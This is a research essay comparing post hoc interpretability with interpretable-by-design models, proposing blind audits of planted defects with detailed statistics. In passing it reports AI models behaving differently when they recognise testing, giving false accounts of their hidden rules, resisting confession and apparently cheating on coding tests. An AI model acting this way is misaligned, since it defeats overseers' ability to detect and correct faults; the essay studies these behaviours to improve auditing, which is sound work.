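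Bridges would also make weight-sparse training a competitor to sparse autoencoders. Gao and colleagues note that one can view each bridge as a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations. Both methods would then explain the same dense model, so researchers could compare them on benchmarks that keep its weights fixed.

Steerling-8B combines the approaches in the other direction. To estimate how much each input token contributed to an output, its developers use integrated gradients, a post hoc method from 2017. The method starts from an embedding that represents a missing token and moves in $S$ small steps to the embedding of the actual token, adding up the gradients along the way:

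$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} (T_i - T_0)^\top\, \nabla \ell_y\!\left(T_0 + \tfrac{s}{S}(T_i - T_0)\right).$$

$T_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, $T_0$ is the starting point, and $\ell_y$ is the score for output $y$. For most language models, any choice of $T_0$ is somewhat arbitrary. Steerling-8B learned by filling in masked tokens, so the mask's embedding is a natural choice. In this case, a training decision makes a post hoc tool more trustworthy.

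Madsen and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they say the model was trained on every state along the path. During training, each position holds either the mask or a real token, never a blend of the two, so training covers only the ends of the path. If one token moves at a time, as the formula suggests, the steps add up to roughly the change in output from masking that token, however the model behaves in between. But then the developers could measure the same change by masking each token and rerunning the model.

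A third combination joins concept bottlenecks to sparse autoencoders. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) began with an autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on the activations of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. They scored each feature on how well it matched a named concept and on whether amplifying it made a connected language model mention that concept. Only 19 percent of the features scored above average on both.

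This is less damning than it sounds, because "above average" is a relative standard. About 39 percent of the features scored above average on interpretability and 44 percent on steerability, so 17 percent would have done so on both if the scores were unrelated. The more interesting result is that the scores are nearly unrelated, so an analyst who picks a feature because its meaning is clear is only slightly more likely to be able to steer with it.

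The autoencoder also lacked many concepts that a user might want. It had features for 96 percent of a simple set of visual concepts, but for only 73 and 55 percent of two larger sets related to ImageNet, the image collection the researchers had trained it on. Some of the missing concepts may be present under another name, since the labelling program gives each feature only the name that matches it best.

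Kulkarni and colleagues' solution has four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the frozen vision model.
2. Score every feature for interpretability and steerability.
3. Delete the features with the lowest combined scores.
4. Train a small concept bottleneck beside the remaining features, using concepts that the user chose and the autoencoder lacks.

The reported gains over ordinary sparse autoencoders average 32.1 percent in interpretability and 14.5 percent in steerability. Part of the improvement is probably automatic, because deleting the worst features raises the average.

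A related system, DN-CBM, uses the autoencoder's features as the bottleneck and trains a linear layer to classify images from them. It doesn't need a list of concepts in advance, and its last step is as readable as that of Koh and colleagues' linear bottlenecks if someone can work out what the features mean.

The two approaches may become even harder to tell apart if developers use post hoc findings to decide how to train the next model. *Intentional design*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes using interpretability to steer training. Comparisons are still needed even when the approaches can be usefully combined. Kulkarni and colleagues' method is post hoc, since the vision model stays frozen, and they compared it with other autoencoders. A developer planning a new vision model would still want to know whether building in the concepts from the start would work better.

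### Finding concepts and acting on them

Kulkarni and colleagues see the two tools as complementary because an autoencoder can discover concepts, whereas a bottleneck gives the user control over concepts chosen beforehand. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue the first point in more detail in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*. They divide tasks by whether the concept is an input or an output. It is an input when the user already has it, as when asking whether a text mentions dogs or telling a model to be less flattering. It is an output when the user wants to find it, as when asking what makes certain headlines popular or what a model represents while adding two numbers.

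According to Peng and colleagues, this distinction separates the failures of sparse autoencoders from their successes. The autoencoders lost to simpler methods in AxBench and in the tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, where the researchers supplied the concepts. They did well at suggesting hypotheses about headlines and revealing intermediate steps in a language model's work. The autoencoders may have failed at detection because their features come from the model's activations and can't contain more information than those activations, which a probe can use directly. But a probe can't list concepts that nobody thought to look for.

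The distinction is useful, but the evidence supports it less clearly than Peng and colleagues suggest. In the later AuditBench, the agent had to discover an unknown behaviour, yet sparse autoencoders helped it less than a tool that didn't use the model's internals. An autoencoder can reveal unexpected concepts and still be less effective for finding a fault than questioning the model.

The distinction between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones also doesn't match the one between post hoc and by-design methods. Steering vectors and probes are post hoc methods that people use to act on known concepts, while researchers still have to discover the concepts in weight-sparse transformers, which are interpretable by design. Peng and colleagues' argument is therefore a good reason not to judge a sparse autoencoder only by its steering score, but it doesn't justify exempting all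 post hoc methods from comparison with all interpretable-by-design models.

Debugging usually requires both finding a problem and fixing it. With the biographies, a team could use an autoencoder to find the reliance on gender and a bottleneck to remove it, but a developer would still want to know whether this works better than SHIFT, which used the same autoencoder features for both steps.

### Practical tasks or full understanding

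Perhaps neither approach is ready for a direct comparison. A test now might mostly measure how much engineering work each has received, and funders might abandon the loser just before it became useful. Whether this justifies waiting depends partly on how researchers should measure progress in the meantime, which Nanda's team and Leo Gao debated in December 2025.

The team at Google DeepMind wants researchers to choose practical tasks on current models, such as discovering a hidden goal, and to try the simplest methods first. It regrets judging its own work on sparse autoencoders by reconstruction and sparsity. It improved those scores, but didn't know what a given reconstruction error meant for anything an analyst might want to do. It thinks researchers should also judge attempts at full understanding by what they achieve on tasks.

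Its main example is a safety evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising that it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector associated with this recognition, the misaligned behaviour returned in roughly 8 percent of cases. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. This is strong evidence that an analyst can get useful results from a frontier model without understanding most of it. We don't know how a by-design model would have done, because nobody had one of similar capability.

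Leo Gao, first author of the work on weight-sparse transformers, defended full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares current methods to debugging by printing a program's variables one at a time, which takes many experiments and can mislead. With a proper debugger, a programmer notices many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, and thinks a fix that people understand is more likely to keep working on them, or at least to give some warning before it fails.

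Gao concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding he can think of, but he points to progress on weaker ones. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues explained how a small dense model identifies who receives something in a sentence, using a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao says his team's sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The tasks and models were different, and he acknowledges in a footnote that training new models makes the results "somewhat harder to compare" with explanations of existing ones. He guesses that his methods will extend to existing models, and the bridges are meant to make that possible.

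Other researchers soon criticised both positions. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* thought full understanding was unattainable, partly because models can compensate when an analyst disables a component, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Another defended the ambitious approach, arguing that relying on an interpretability signal creates pressure for models to evade it, and that deeper understanding might be more robust to this. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* worried that choosing research by its expected impact would discourage the curiosity behind major discoveries.

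*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply from later that December, credits the pragmatic side with tying research to actual behaviour but argues that both sides miss something. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh rejects the middle ground and tells researchers to "commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric".

The debate between the ambitious and pragmatic positions is separate from the one between by-design and post hoc methods. Gao counts Anthropic's circuit tracing, which is post hoc, as part of the ambitious programme, and the pragmatic position allows for a by-design model that does well on a task. His comparison with a debugger suggests a way to test the two approaches against each other. If readable circuits help in the way he describes, people debugging a small weight-sparse model should need fewer experiments to find a planted defect than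 people debugging a dense model of equal capability. Weight-sparse models could fail this test today and pass it in five years, so a funder shouldn't treat one result as final. That is a reason to repeat the test as the methods improve, and researchers can run it at the scale where weight-sparse models already work.

### What a guarantee covers

Some by-design researchers object to testing the two approaches against each other for the opposite reason, because they think post hoc explanations lack something that no test score can supply. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of by-design language models, makes a case like Rudin's against newer tools such as sparse autoencoders, though it accepts that experiments on a model's internal parts partly solve the problem. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) similarly criticizes mechanistic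 methods for approximating faithfulness without enforcing it through the model's structure.

Madsen and colleagues give the most precise version. They call a model inherently interpretable, for a particular kind of explanation, if its training satisfies five conditions:

1. The variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
2. The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention to within a fixed tolerance.
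3. Training covered the kind of intervention involved.
4. The human descriptions of the variables are accurate.
5. The variables account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the rest.

A post hoc explanation might meet all five, but ordinary training does nothing to ensure that it does. Madsen and colleagues call this a "targeted guarantee" about particular questions and don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

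A linear last step guarantees the first two conditions for Steerling-8B's concepts but can't guarantee the fourth, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. If gender leaks into "hospital care", the predicted effect of switching that concept off is still exact, but the auditor is wrong about what the concept encodes. The developers have to test whether the concept descriptions are accurate, just as a post hoc analyst does.

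Steerling-8B's third type of explanation, a list of related training passages, has no such guarantee. The developers translate the model's activations into the embedding space of a different model and search there for similar text. They describe this as a proxy for influence, not a causal account.

Madsen and colleagues also point out that two equally accurate models can work differently inside, so an explanation of one may contradict an explanation of the other. This hardly matters to someone auditing one finished model, who only needs to know how that model works. It matters more to a developer who trains a new version every few months, because a post hoc team may have to interpret a new set of features each time, while a by-design team can keep its list of concepts. An audit of a single model would miss this advantage of the by-design approach.

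Yang also argues that post hoc methods recover readable states only after the model has produced its output, which is too late to stop an AI agent from doing something irreversible. This is true of many circuit analyses, but a probe can read activations while the model is running, and researchers have steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 by changing its activations before it answered. Yang's requirement that states be readable before the agent acts is reasonable for an agent that can spend money or delete files, and both approaches could try to meet it.

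Guarantees and test results meet different needs, but a developer can compare them when they support the same claim. For example, both could support the claim that changing the pronouns in a biography will almost never change the predicted profession. A team with an interpretable-by-design model could argue for this from the model's structure, and a team using post hoc methods could argue for it from experiments on a dense model. An independent tester could then check both models on new biographies.

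### When the choice is open

The two approaches compete for the same job when a developer or funder can choose either one to show that a model is free of a certain kind of fault, and when the result of comparing them could change that choice.

Suppose a company is about to build a system that sorts patients' messages by urgency, and expects a serious fault to cost $L$ if it stays in the system. A post hoc team would find and repair the fault with probability $q_p$, and a by-design team with probability $q_d$. The by-design model costs $K$ more, counting extra training, concept labels and any lost accuracy. If the models are otherwise equally likely to have the fault, the by-design model is worth its extra cost when

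$$L\,(q_d - q_p) > K.$$

Since $q_d$ can't exceed 1, a contest can lead the company to pay for the by-design model only if $K < L(1-q_p)$. With $L$ at \$10 million and $q_p$ at 60 percent, a perfect by-design model could save at most \$4 million. If it costs an extra \$1 million, it has to repair the fault more than 70 percent of the time to be worth buying, and a contest could show whether it does. If it costs an extra \$5 million, the company should choose the dense model whatever the contest shows.

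By this standard, a frontier developer has little reason to test today's weight-sparse transformers as replacements for its main model. The case for testing concept modules is stronger because their drawbacks may be small. The case is stronger still for small classifiers. A regulator who has only the finished weights can't choose a by-design model.

A research funder is in a different position because $K$ isn't fixed. Further research might make by-design models cheaper, so a funder could want to know whether they help with debugging even if they are still too expensive to deploy. DARPA, the US National Science Foundation and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation may soon face this decision, since teams from either side could apply to their joint AI Forge programme. Yang reports that the programme has interpretability among its three research priorities and seeks AI agents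 that people can audit and control while the agents operate.

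## The experiments that would most change how researchers divide their effort

Decision theorists would judge an experiment comparing the two approaches by its value of information, which is how much better a decision turns out, on average, when the person making it sees the result first.

### What a test is worth to a funder

Suppose a funder has one more grant to award, either for post hoc methods or for interpretable-by-design models, and thinks post hoc work has a 70 percent chance of being the better use of it. The right choice pays 10 and the wrong one pays 2. All of these numbers are illustrative. A funder who decides now should choose post hoc work and can expect

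$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 2 = 7.6.$$

Suppose the funder can first run a test that picks the better approach 80 percent of the time, whichever one that is. The result will favour by-design models in 38 percent of cases: 24 percent in which they really are better (0.3 × 0.8) and 14 percent in which the test is wrong (0.7 × 0.2). By-design models then have a 63 percent chance of being better, so the funder should switch to them. A funder who always follows the test can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, which is 0.8 more than the 7.6 expected without it. If the right choice pays \$10 million and the wrong one \$2 million, the funder should be willing to spend up to \$800,000 on the test.

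A test that is right only 70 percent of the time adds nothing. A result favouring by-design models would be as likely to be wrong as right, so the funder would have no reason to switch, and the opposite result would only confirm the original choice. If $p$ is the funder's confidence in the approach that looks better now, and $a$ is the accuracy of the test, then

$$\text{value of the test} = 8 \times \max(0,\; a - p),$$

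where 8 is the difference between the two payoffs. A funder who is 90 percent sure needs a test that is more than 90 percent accurate. An undecided funder gains 2.4 from the test that is right 80 percent of the time. People who feel sure of their own approach therefore have little reason to pay for a contest, and an undecided funder is a more natural sponsor.

Errors in one direction can matter more than errors in the other. A strict test that missed half of the cases in which by-design models are better, but wrongly favoured them only 5 percent of the time, would raise the expected payoff to about 8.5. That is slightly more than the test that is right 80 percent of the time whichever approach is better. A funder who leans towards post hoc work therefore has reason to prefer a test that rarely favours by-design models by mistake.

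Real funders can also split their money. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of the amount spent on the better approach, the best split gives each approach a share equal to its probability of being better. This funder would therefore give 70 percent to post hoc work and 30 percent to by-design models. Even the test that is right 70 percent of the time is then useful, because a post hoc win would raise the post hoc share to about 84 percent and a by-design win would lower it to 50 percent.

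The present division of effort is a poor guide to what the odds should be. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, says mechanistic interpretability has grown in five years from a handful of people to potentially hundreds. Much of that growth was in post hoc work, but it reflects what attracted researchers, which may not be what would help most. Acknowledgements name a paper's funders but don't show which approach the money was meant to support. Orgad and colleagues, for instance, thank the charity Coefficient Giving, the US National Science Foundation and a programme on safe and explainable AI at ARPA-H, the US agency for advanced health research.

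### Experiment A: a blind audit with and without internals

In the first experiment, auditors look for a planted defect without knowing what it is. Some audit a dense model and others an interpretable-by-design model, which the organisers have matched for capability and defect strength under the rules of a recipe-based benchmark. Half of the auditors in each group can use the model's internals, with whatever tools suit it. The other half can only give the model inputs and read its outputs. The measure is the share of audits that find the defect. Suppose the results are:

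| Model | Without internals | With internals | Gain from internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| Interpretable by design | 45% | 75% | 30 points |

The by-design model's extra benefit is 30 − 15 = 15 points. If the organisers had compared only 75 with 55 percent, they would have attributed the full 20-point advantage to readable internals, even though 5 of those points arose because the by-design model was easier to audit from the outside.

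In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) show why the auditors without access to a model's internals are needed. They fine-tuned 720 small dense models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. An automated analyst saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and tried to predict the model's other decisions. Some models had learned to describe their rule accurately, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a false rule.

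Asking for explanations worked at least as well as any tool that used the internals when the explanations were honest. When they were absent or false, the best tools, which used gradients, added 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. A subsequent automated search of 78 further experiments found only modest improvements.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let $D$ be the decisions the analyst has seen, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. For an ideal analyst,

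$$\text{gain in accuracy from } W \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)},$$

where $I$ is the information that $W$ gives about $Y$ beyond what $D$, $V$ and $X$ already reveal. If $I$ is 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits), the tool can add at most 10 points. If a model willingly describes its own defect, $I$ may be close to zero and the contest can't separate the two approaches. The models in the blind audit therefore shouldn't confess when asked.

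A gain of 15 points in the dense model may be optimistic. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that the tools that used model internals raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by between 3 and 4 points on models trained more strongly against confession.

### How many audits it would take

With success rates $p_1$ to $p_4$ in the four groups and an extra benefit of $\delta$, the number of independent audits per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the benefit, in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, is

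$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.9225}{0.15^2} \approx 320.$$

That is about 1,300 audits, which would take one person more than five working years at one audit a day. Automated auditors make that many manageable. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each of 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, or more than 11,000 audits.

But 16 audits of one model aren't independent. Using only ordinary conversation, the AuditBench agent discovered a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. After the first few runs on either behaviour, each further run added little information.

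Ignoring this clustering makes results look far more precise than they are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example from a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44, and allowing for the shared passages raised it to 1.34. The required sample grows with the square of the ratio between these two errors, so a blind audit with equally strong clustering would need about 3,000 audits per group instead of 320. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, provides statistics of this kind, so organisers wouldn't have to write the calculations themselves.

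A better design reduces the problem. Miller separates the variation in scores into differences in difficulty and luck on a single attempt. If difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, these contribute 1/12 and 1/6. Repeating each audit $K$ times reduces only the luck:

$$\text{variance for one defect} = \frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{6K}.$$

Planting the same defects in both models can remove much of the rest, because a hard defect then lowers success in every group. The table applies these figures to the 15-point benefit, with average success of 50 percent in each group.

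| Audits of each defect per group | Defects per group, if each group has different ones | Defects needed, if all groups share them and difficulty cancels completely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 350 | about 230 |
| 4 | about 175 | about 60 |
| 16 | about 130 | about 15 |

The last column is a best case, because difficulty cancels completely only if internals help equally with every defect, and in AuditBench they didn't. With 16 audits per defect, the number of defects needed is probably between 15 and 130, so AuditBench's 14 behaviours would be slightly too few even in the best case. Producing more is feasible, at least in small models, since Zhong and colleagues trained 720 for *Pando*.

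If the by-design model's extra benefit is 5 points instead of 15, the number of independent audits needed to detect it rises to about 2,900 per group. Establishing that there is no difference is also hard. With 320 audits per group, an observed extra benefit of zero would have a 95 percent interval from about −10 to +10 points, which would not rule out a useful advantage. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way takes about 1,400 audits per group.

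These calculations cover only random error. The audit has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real 15-point advantage for by-design models, and a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly finding an advantage for them when there is none. With those error rates, the audit would raise the funder's expected payoff from 7.6 to about 9.4 if success at auditing alone determined which grant was better. The earlier example used a more cautious 8.4 because planted defects may differ from real ones, and the better auditing method may still be too costly to use.

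### When planting the defect damages the model

An interpretability tool can look worse than it is when tested on a model that has lost its ordinary abilities. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) planted the same rules in new versions of 80 *Pando* models using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one response over another. The original models had learned the rules by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate a target response.

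On average, the original models had 85.7 percent of their base model's score for chat quality, but only 46.7 percent on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. DPO recovered much of the loss. The models that improved most in general knowledge and chat quality also tended to be the ones where the rule became easier to reveal with the logit lens, a post hoc tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words.

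In a separate set of 19 models, the logit lens also did better on models that kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). The evidence is correlational, and the 19 models contained only three different planted quirks, but *Pando*'s poor result for the logit lens may be partly due to how its models were made.

For a contest between the two approaches, the risk is that one planting method damages one kind of model more. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing each altered model with its own unaltered base in three respects:

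- whether it shows the planted behaviour when the trigger is present, and not when the trigger is missing
- whether it keeps its general knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation
- whether its written reasoning and internal activations still look like those of the base model on unrelated text

They also describe a way to limit the damage, by averaging the weights of the altered model with those of its base:

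$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{base}} + q\,W_{\text{altered}}.$$

The defect has its full strength at $q = 1$ and is gone at $q = 0$. Organisers could lower $q$ in whichever model had learned the defect more strongly.

This is harder to do with weight-sparse transformers. All three teams planted behaviours with LoRA, whose added weights would make many of the zero weights nonzero and destroy the sparsity being tested. Organisers would have to keep the zeros fixed during the extra training, or plant the defect in the original training data.

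The automated auditor needs checking too. In two thirds of the runs where the AuditBench agent had access to one particular tool, it never used it. In another case, the autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong hint that the model was cheating on coding tests, but the agent asked only general questions about code. An agent that fails to use such information could underrate either approach. Thirty human audits in each of the two groups with access to internals would still be worth doing, although their margin of error of about 24 points means they could reveal only a very large mistake by the automated auditor.

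If the by-design model's extra benefit is clearly above zero, that would favour moving effort to by-design work. If the whole interval lies below 5 points, post hoc work looks better, since it doesn't require a new model. If internals help very little in either model, the funder should consider moving money from both approaches to better ways of questioning models.

### Experiment B: repairing a fault that everyone knows about

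In the second experiment, the organisers tell every team what is wrong with its model. One team edits concepts or circuits in an interpretable-by-design model, another edits features or activations in a dense model, and a third fine-tunes the same dense model without interpreting it.

The score is the damage each repair does when all of them correct the fault equally. Most repairs have an adjustable strength, and a stronger repair usually corrects more and breaks more. Suppose one repair removes 90 percent of a fault and breaks 4 percent of the model's other answers, while another removes 60 percent and breaks 1 percent. We can't tell from these figures which is better. If the organisers adjust both until each removes 80 percent of the fault, they might find that the first is better because it breaks 2 percent of other answers while the second breaks 3 percent.

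Orgad and colleagues propose a similar standard, which they call specificity. For example, editing a neuron that controls a review's sentiment should change the review's tone but not its facts or the model's other abilities. The organisers should also report how often an edit makes individual answers worse. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* warns that steering can work on some inputs and fail or cause unintended effects on others, which an average would hide.

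The experiment should limit the number of examples used for fine-tuning. With thousands of correctly labelled examples of the fault, fine-tuning may well beat both kinds of interpretability, but a hospital that has just discovered a fault might have ten. Testing fine-tuning with 10, 100 and 1,000 examples would show how many it needs to match editing the model's internals. The organisers could then give every repaired model the same further training and check whether the fault returns.

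This experiment needs fewer defects than the blind audit because everyone repairs the same ones, and the outcome is a percentage instead of a simple success or failure. If the difference in damage between two methods varies from defect to defect with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, detecting an average difference of 1 point takes

$$n = 7.84 \times \left(\frac{2}{1}\right)^2 \approx 31$$

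defects. Each repair also needs a few thousand test inputs, so that random errors in the damage score don't swamp the difference.

If edits to the by-design model did the least damage, a funder would have a reason to pay for such models where faults have serious consequences. If edits to the dense model did just as little damage, post hoc work would be the better investment. If fine-tuning on only a few examples beat both, the case for using either approach to repair models would be weaker, though either could still be useful for diagnosis. Orgad and colleagues say that practitioners who want better models will need decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives with little extra effort, and they admit that many lines of research don't yet have it.

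### Experiment C: defects that the concept library doesn't name

The third experiment repeats the audit with internals, using some defects that the by-design model's concept library names and some that it doesn't. Suppose the success rates are:

| Defect | Dense model | By-design model |
|---|---|---|
| Named in the library | 55% | 75% |
| Not named in the library | 50% | 40% |

The by-design model might do worse on unnamed defects because the auditors trust its labels and overlook a cue that has leaked into the wrong concept. If a share $c$ of real faults are in the library, the success rates over all faults are

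$$50 + 5c \;\text{ for the dense model}, \qquad 40 + 35c \;\text{ for the by-design model}.$$

They are equal when $c$ is one third. In this example, a developer who expects the library to cover more than a third of real faults should prefer the by-design model.

The by-design model loses 35 points when the defects are outside the library, and the dense model loses 5. Detecting this 30-point difference between the drops takes only about 80 independent audits per group. A 15-point difference takes about 320, as in the blind audit. If all the defects in the blind audit were in the library, that audit would already supply half of the groups.

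A library can cover a defect only partly. Wang and colleagues also planted three biases in medical models, which made them diagnose rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, recommend more aggressive treatment for young patients and choose lower doses for Asian patients. A library could easily have concepts for "women" and "rheumatoid arthritis" without one for the unwarranted link between them. The organisers should plant some defects where the library has concepts for both parts, some where it has a concept for only one, and some where it has neither.

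Weight-sparse transformers have no library, so for them this experiment would instead test whether auditors can recognise an unfamiliar cue in a readable circuit. If Peng and colleagues are right that sparse autoencoders are best at discovery, auditors using one on a dense model should do nearly as well when the defect has no familiar name as when it has one.

The experiment should include natural defects as well, which a model picks up from ordinary training data. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that develop gradually. They also left the base model's existing quirks in place, so an agent that reported one would have found something real but received no credit for it.

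Nobody has a complete list of natural defects, so the scoring has to change. Each team could submit specific predictions, such as "the model underrates chest pain when the patient mentions anxiety", and an outsider could test them on new data. The score would be the number of confirmed faults, minus a penalty for false predictions.

To estimate how many faults remain undiscovered, the organisers could borrow a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two auditors work separately on the same model. One finds 20 real faults, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The estimated total is

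$$N \approx \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30,$$

so the 25 faults they found between them are most of the total. The estimate is usually too low when both auditors find the same easy faults, but it allows a rough comparison between models whose natural faults differ.

If by-design models keep their advantage on unnamed and natural defects, that is a strong reason to fund them. If they lose it, concept libraries mainly help with faults that developers can foresee. More funding should then go to tools for discovery, including autoencoders for dense models and by-design models that don't depend on a fixed list of concepts.

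### Experiment D: the same audit at several scales

Results from small models may not hold for the large ones that people use. The fourth experiment repeats the blind audit on models of, say, 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, and measures the by-design model's extra benefit at each size.

The computing power needed depends heavily on the model's design. Weight-sparse transformers take 100 to 1,000 times as much to train and run as dense models of similar ability, according to Gao and colleagues. They also found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A model with a concept module takes far less computing power to scale up, so the organisers could test concept modules at all three sizes and weight-sparse transformers only at the smallest.

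The results could change in either direction as models grow. Gao and colleagues found that larger weight-sparse models gave a better combination of capability and small circuits. But they also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which would make any attempt to understand them fully less promising. Larger models may also become better at describing their own faults, or at hiding them, so the organisers should repeat the audits without internals at every size.

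Measuring a change in the benefit takes more audits than measuring the benefit once. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 15-point fall in the benefit between the smallest and largest models, the organisers would need about 640 independent audits in each of eight groups, or roughly 5,100. The middle size would help show whether the decline is steady or sudden, but telling the two apart would take still more audits.

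If the benefit of by-design models holds steady or grows with model size, that would favour by-design research even if today's models are too small to deploy. If the benefit shrinks towards zero, that would favour post hoc work on large models, though by-design models could still be useful as small, high-stakes classifiers. Even results from three model sizes wouldn't justify a confident forecast for a frontier model that uses thousands of times as much computing power as the largest model tested.

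### Which experiment to run first

The value of a test depends on how likely it is to change a decision and how much that change is worth. For the funder above, the test that was right 80 percent of the time had a 38 percent chance of changing the choice. When it did, the funder gained 2.1 on average, so the gain from running the test averaged 0.8 overall. The ranking below applies the same reasoning, but it is an editorial judgement that the sources cited here neither propose nor support.

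| Rank | Experiment | Chance of changing the choice | Stakes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: blind audit | High, since existing comparisons leave the question open | High | Moderate: many planted models, mostly automated audits |
| 2 | C: defects outside the library | High if by-design models win the audit | High | Low for planted defects, moderate for natural ones |
| 3 | B: repair after diagnosis | Medium, since fine-tuning could beat both approaches | Medium | Low: about 31 defects |
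| 4 | D: several scales | Medium | Very high | Very high, especially for weight-sparse transformers |

The blind audit comes first because it directly tests whether readable internals help people find faults. The test of unnamed defects comes second because, without it, a win for by-design models in the audit would be hard to interpret. It also takes little extra work once the audit exists. The repair experiment is the easiest to run, and a small team could reasonably do it first. It ranks third because a likely outcome, a win for fine-tuning, would give little guidance on how to divide money between by-design models and post hoc interpretability.

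The scale experiment could affect decisions about the most expensive models. If the payoffs are 100 and 20 instead of 10 and 2, the same test is worth 8 instead of 0.8. But the experiment's cost probably rises more than tenfold, so a funder should wait for the audit. If there is a 40 percent chance that the audit justifies the larger experiment, waiting reduces its expected cost by 60 percent. Waiting also risks missing a benefit that appears only in larger models.

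People with other priorities should rank the experiments differently. A hospital that knows its classifier has a fault would put repair first. A frontier developer choosing the architecture of its next model may care only about scale.

### Getting both sides to accept the result

Even a test that is right 80 percent of the time won't change how researchers divide their effort if those whose method does worse can explain the result away. When the autoencoder probes at Google DeepMind generalised worse than the team had predicted, one reader replied that the experiment had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few concepts, which isn't specifically a claim about autoencoders. Researchers can also change their minds more than the evidence justifies. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga describes hearing from colleagues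 that autoencoders don't work, and calls this an overcorrection.

Some researchers have indicated what kind of result would change their minds. The Google DeepMind team recommends choosing a task only if success on it would make you believe you had moved closer to your real goal. Gao and colleagues say the discovery that would most limit their programme is that capable models cannot be described simply. These statements are helpful, but neither sets a numerical threshold, so both sides could still disagree about whether a 6-point advantage was enough.

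Other sciences have dealt with this through adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together, sometimes with a neutral referee, and agree beforehand on what each possible result would mean. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising above a certain income, but in 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator, and reported in 2023 that happiness levels off for an unhappy minority but keeps rising for most people. A comparison of by-design and post hoc methods could easily have a similarly mixed result.

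Researchers who agree on a test in advance may still disagree about what its results mean. Supporters of two theories of consciousness, global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory, agreed on opposing predictions before independent laboratories tested them. The results, published in 2025, contradicted some predictions of each theory, but supporters of both continued to defend their theories. The experiment still gave everyone else a record of which predictions had failed.

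For the blind audit, each side could state the extra benefit it expects. Suppose the by-design team predicts 20 points, the post hoc team predicts zero, and the measured benefit is 15 points. With 320 independent audits per group, the standard error is about 5.4 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the result is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{(15-0)^2 - (15-20)^2}{2 \times 5.4^2}\right) \approx 31$$

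times as likely under the by-design team's prediction as under the post hoc team's. A funder who gave the by-design prediction a 30 percent chance beforehand should now give it about 93 percent, provided these were the only two possibilities and the audit was sound. A result of 10 points, halfway between the predictions, shouldn't change the funder's odds at all.

Both teams should preregister the study by publishing a dated plan before anyone sees the data. The plan would fix the main measure, the number of audits, the rule for excluding failed runs and the thresholds for moving effort. The organisers could also publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed answers, so that others can check later that the answers weren't changed. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the defects to the auditors.

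Some journals accept a study based on its plan, before the results exist. A team that loses the comparison then still has its paper, which removes much of the penalty for taking part. An outside group with no method of its own in the contest should conduct the audits, and both teams should have a chance to test that group's tools on practice defects before the count begins.
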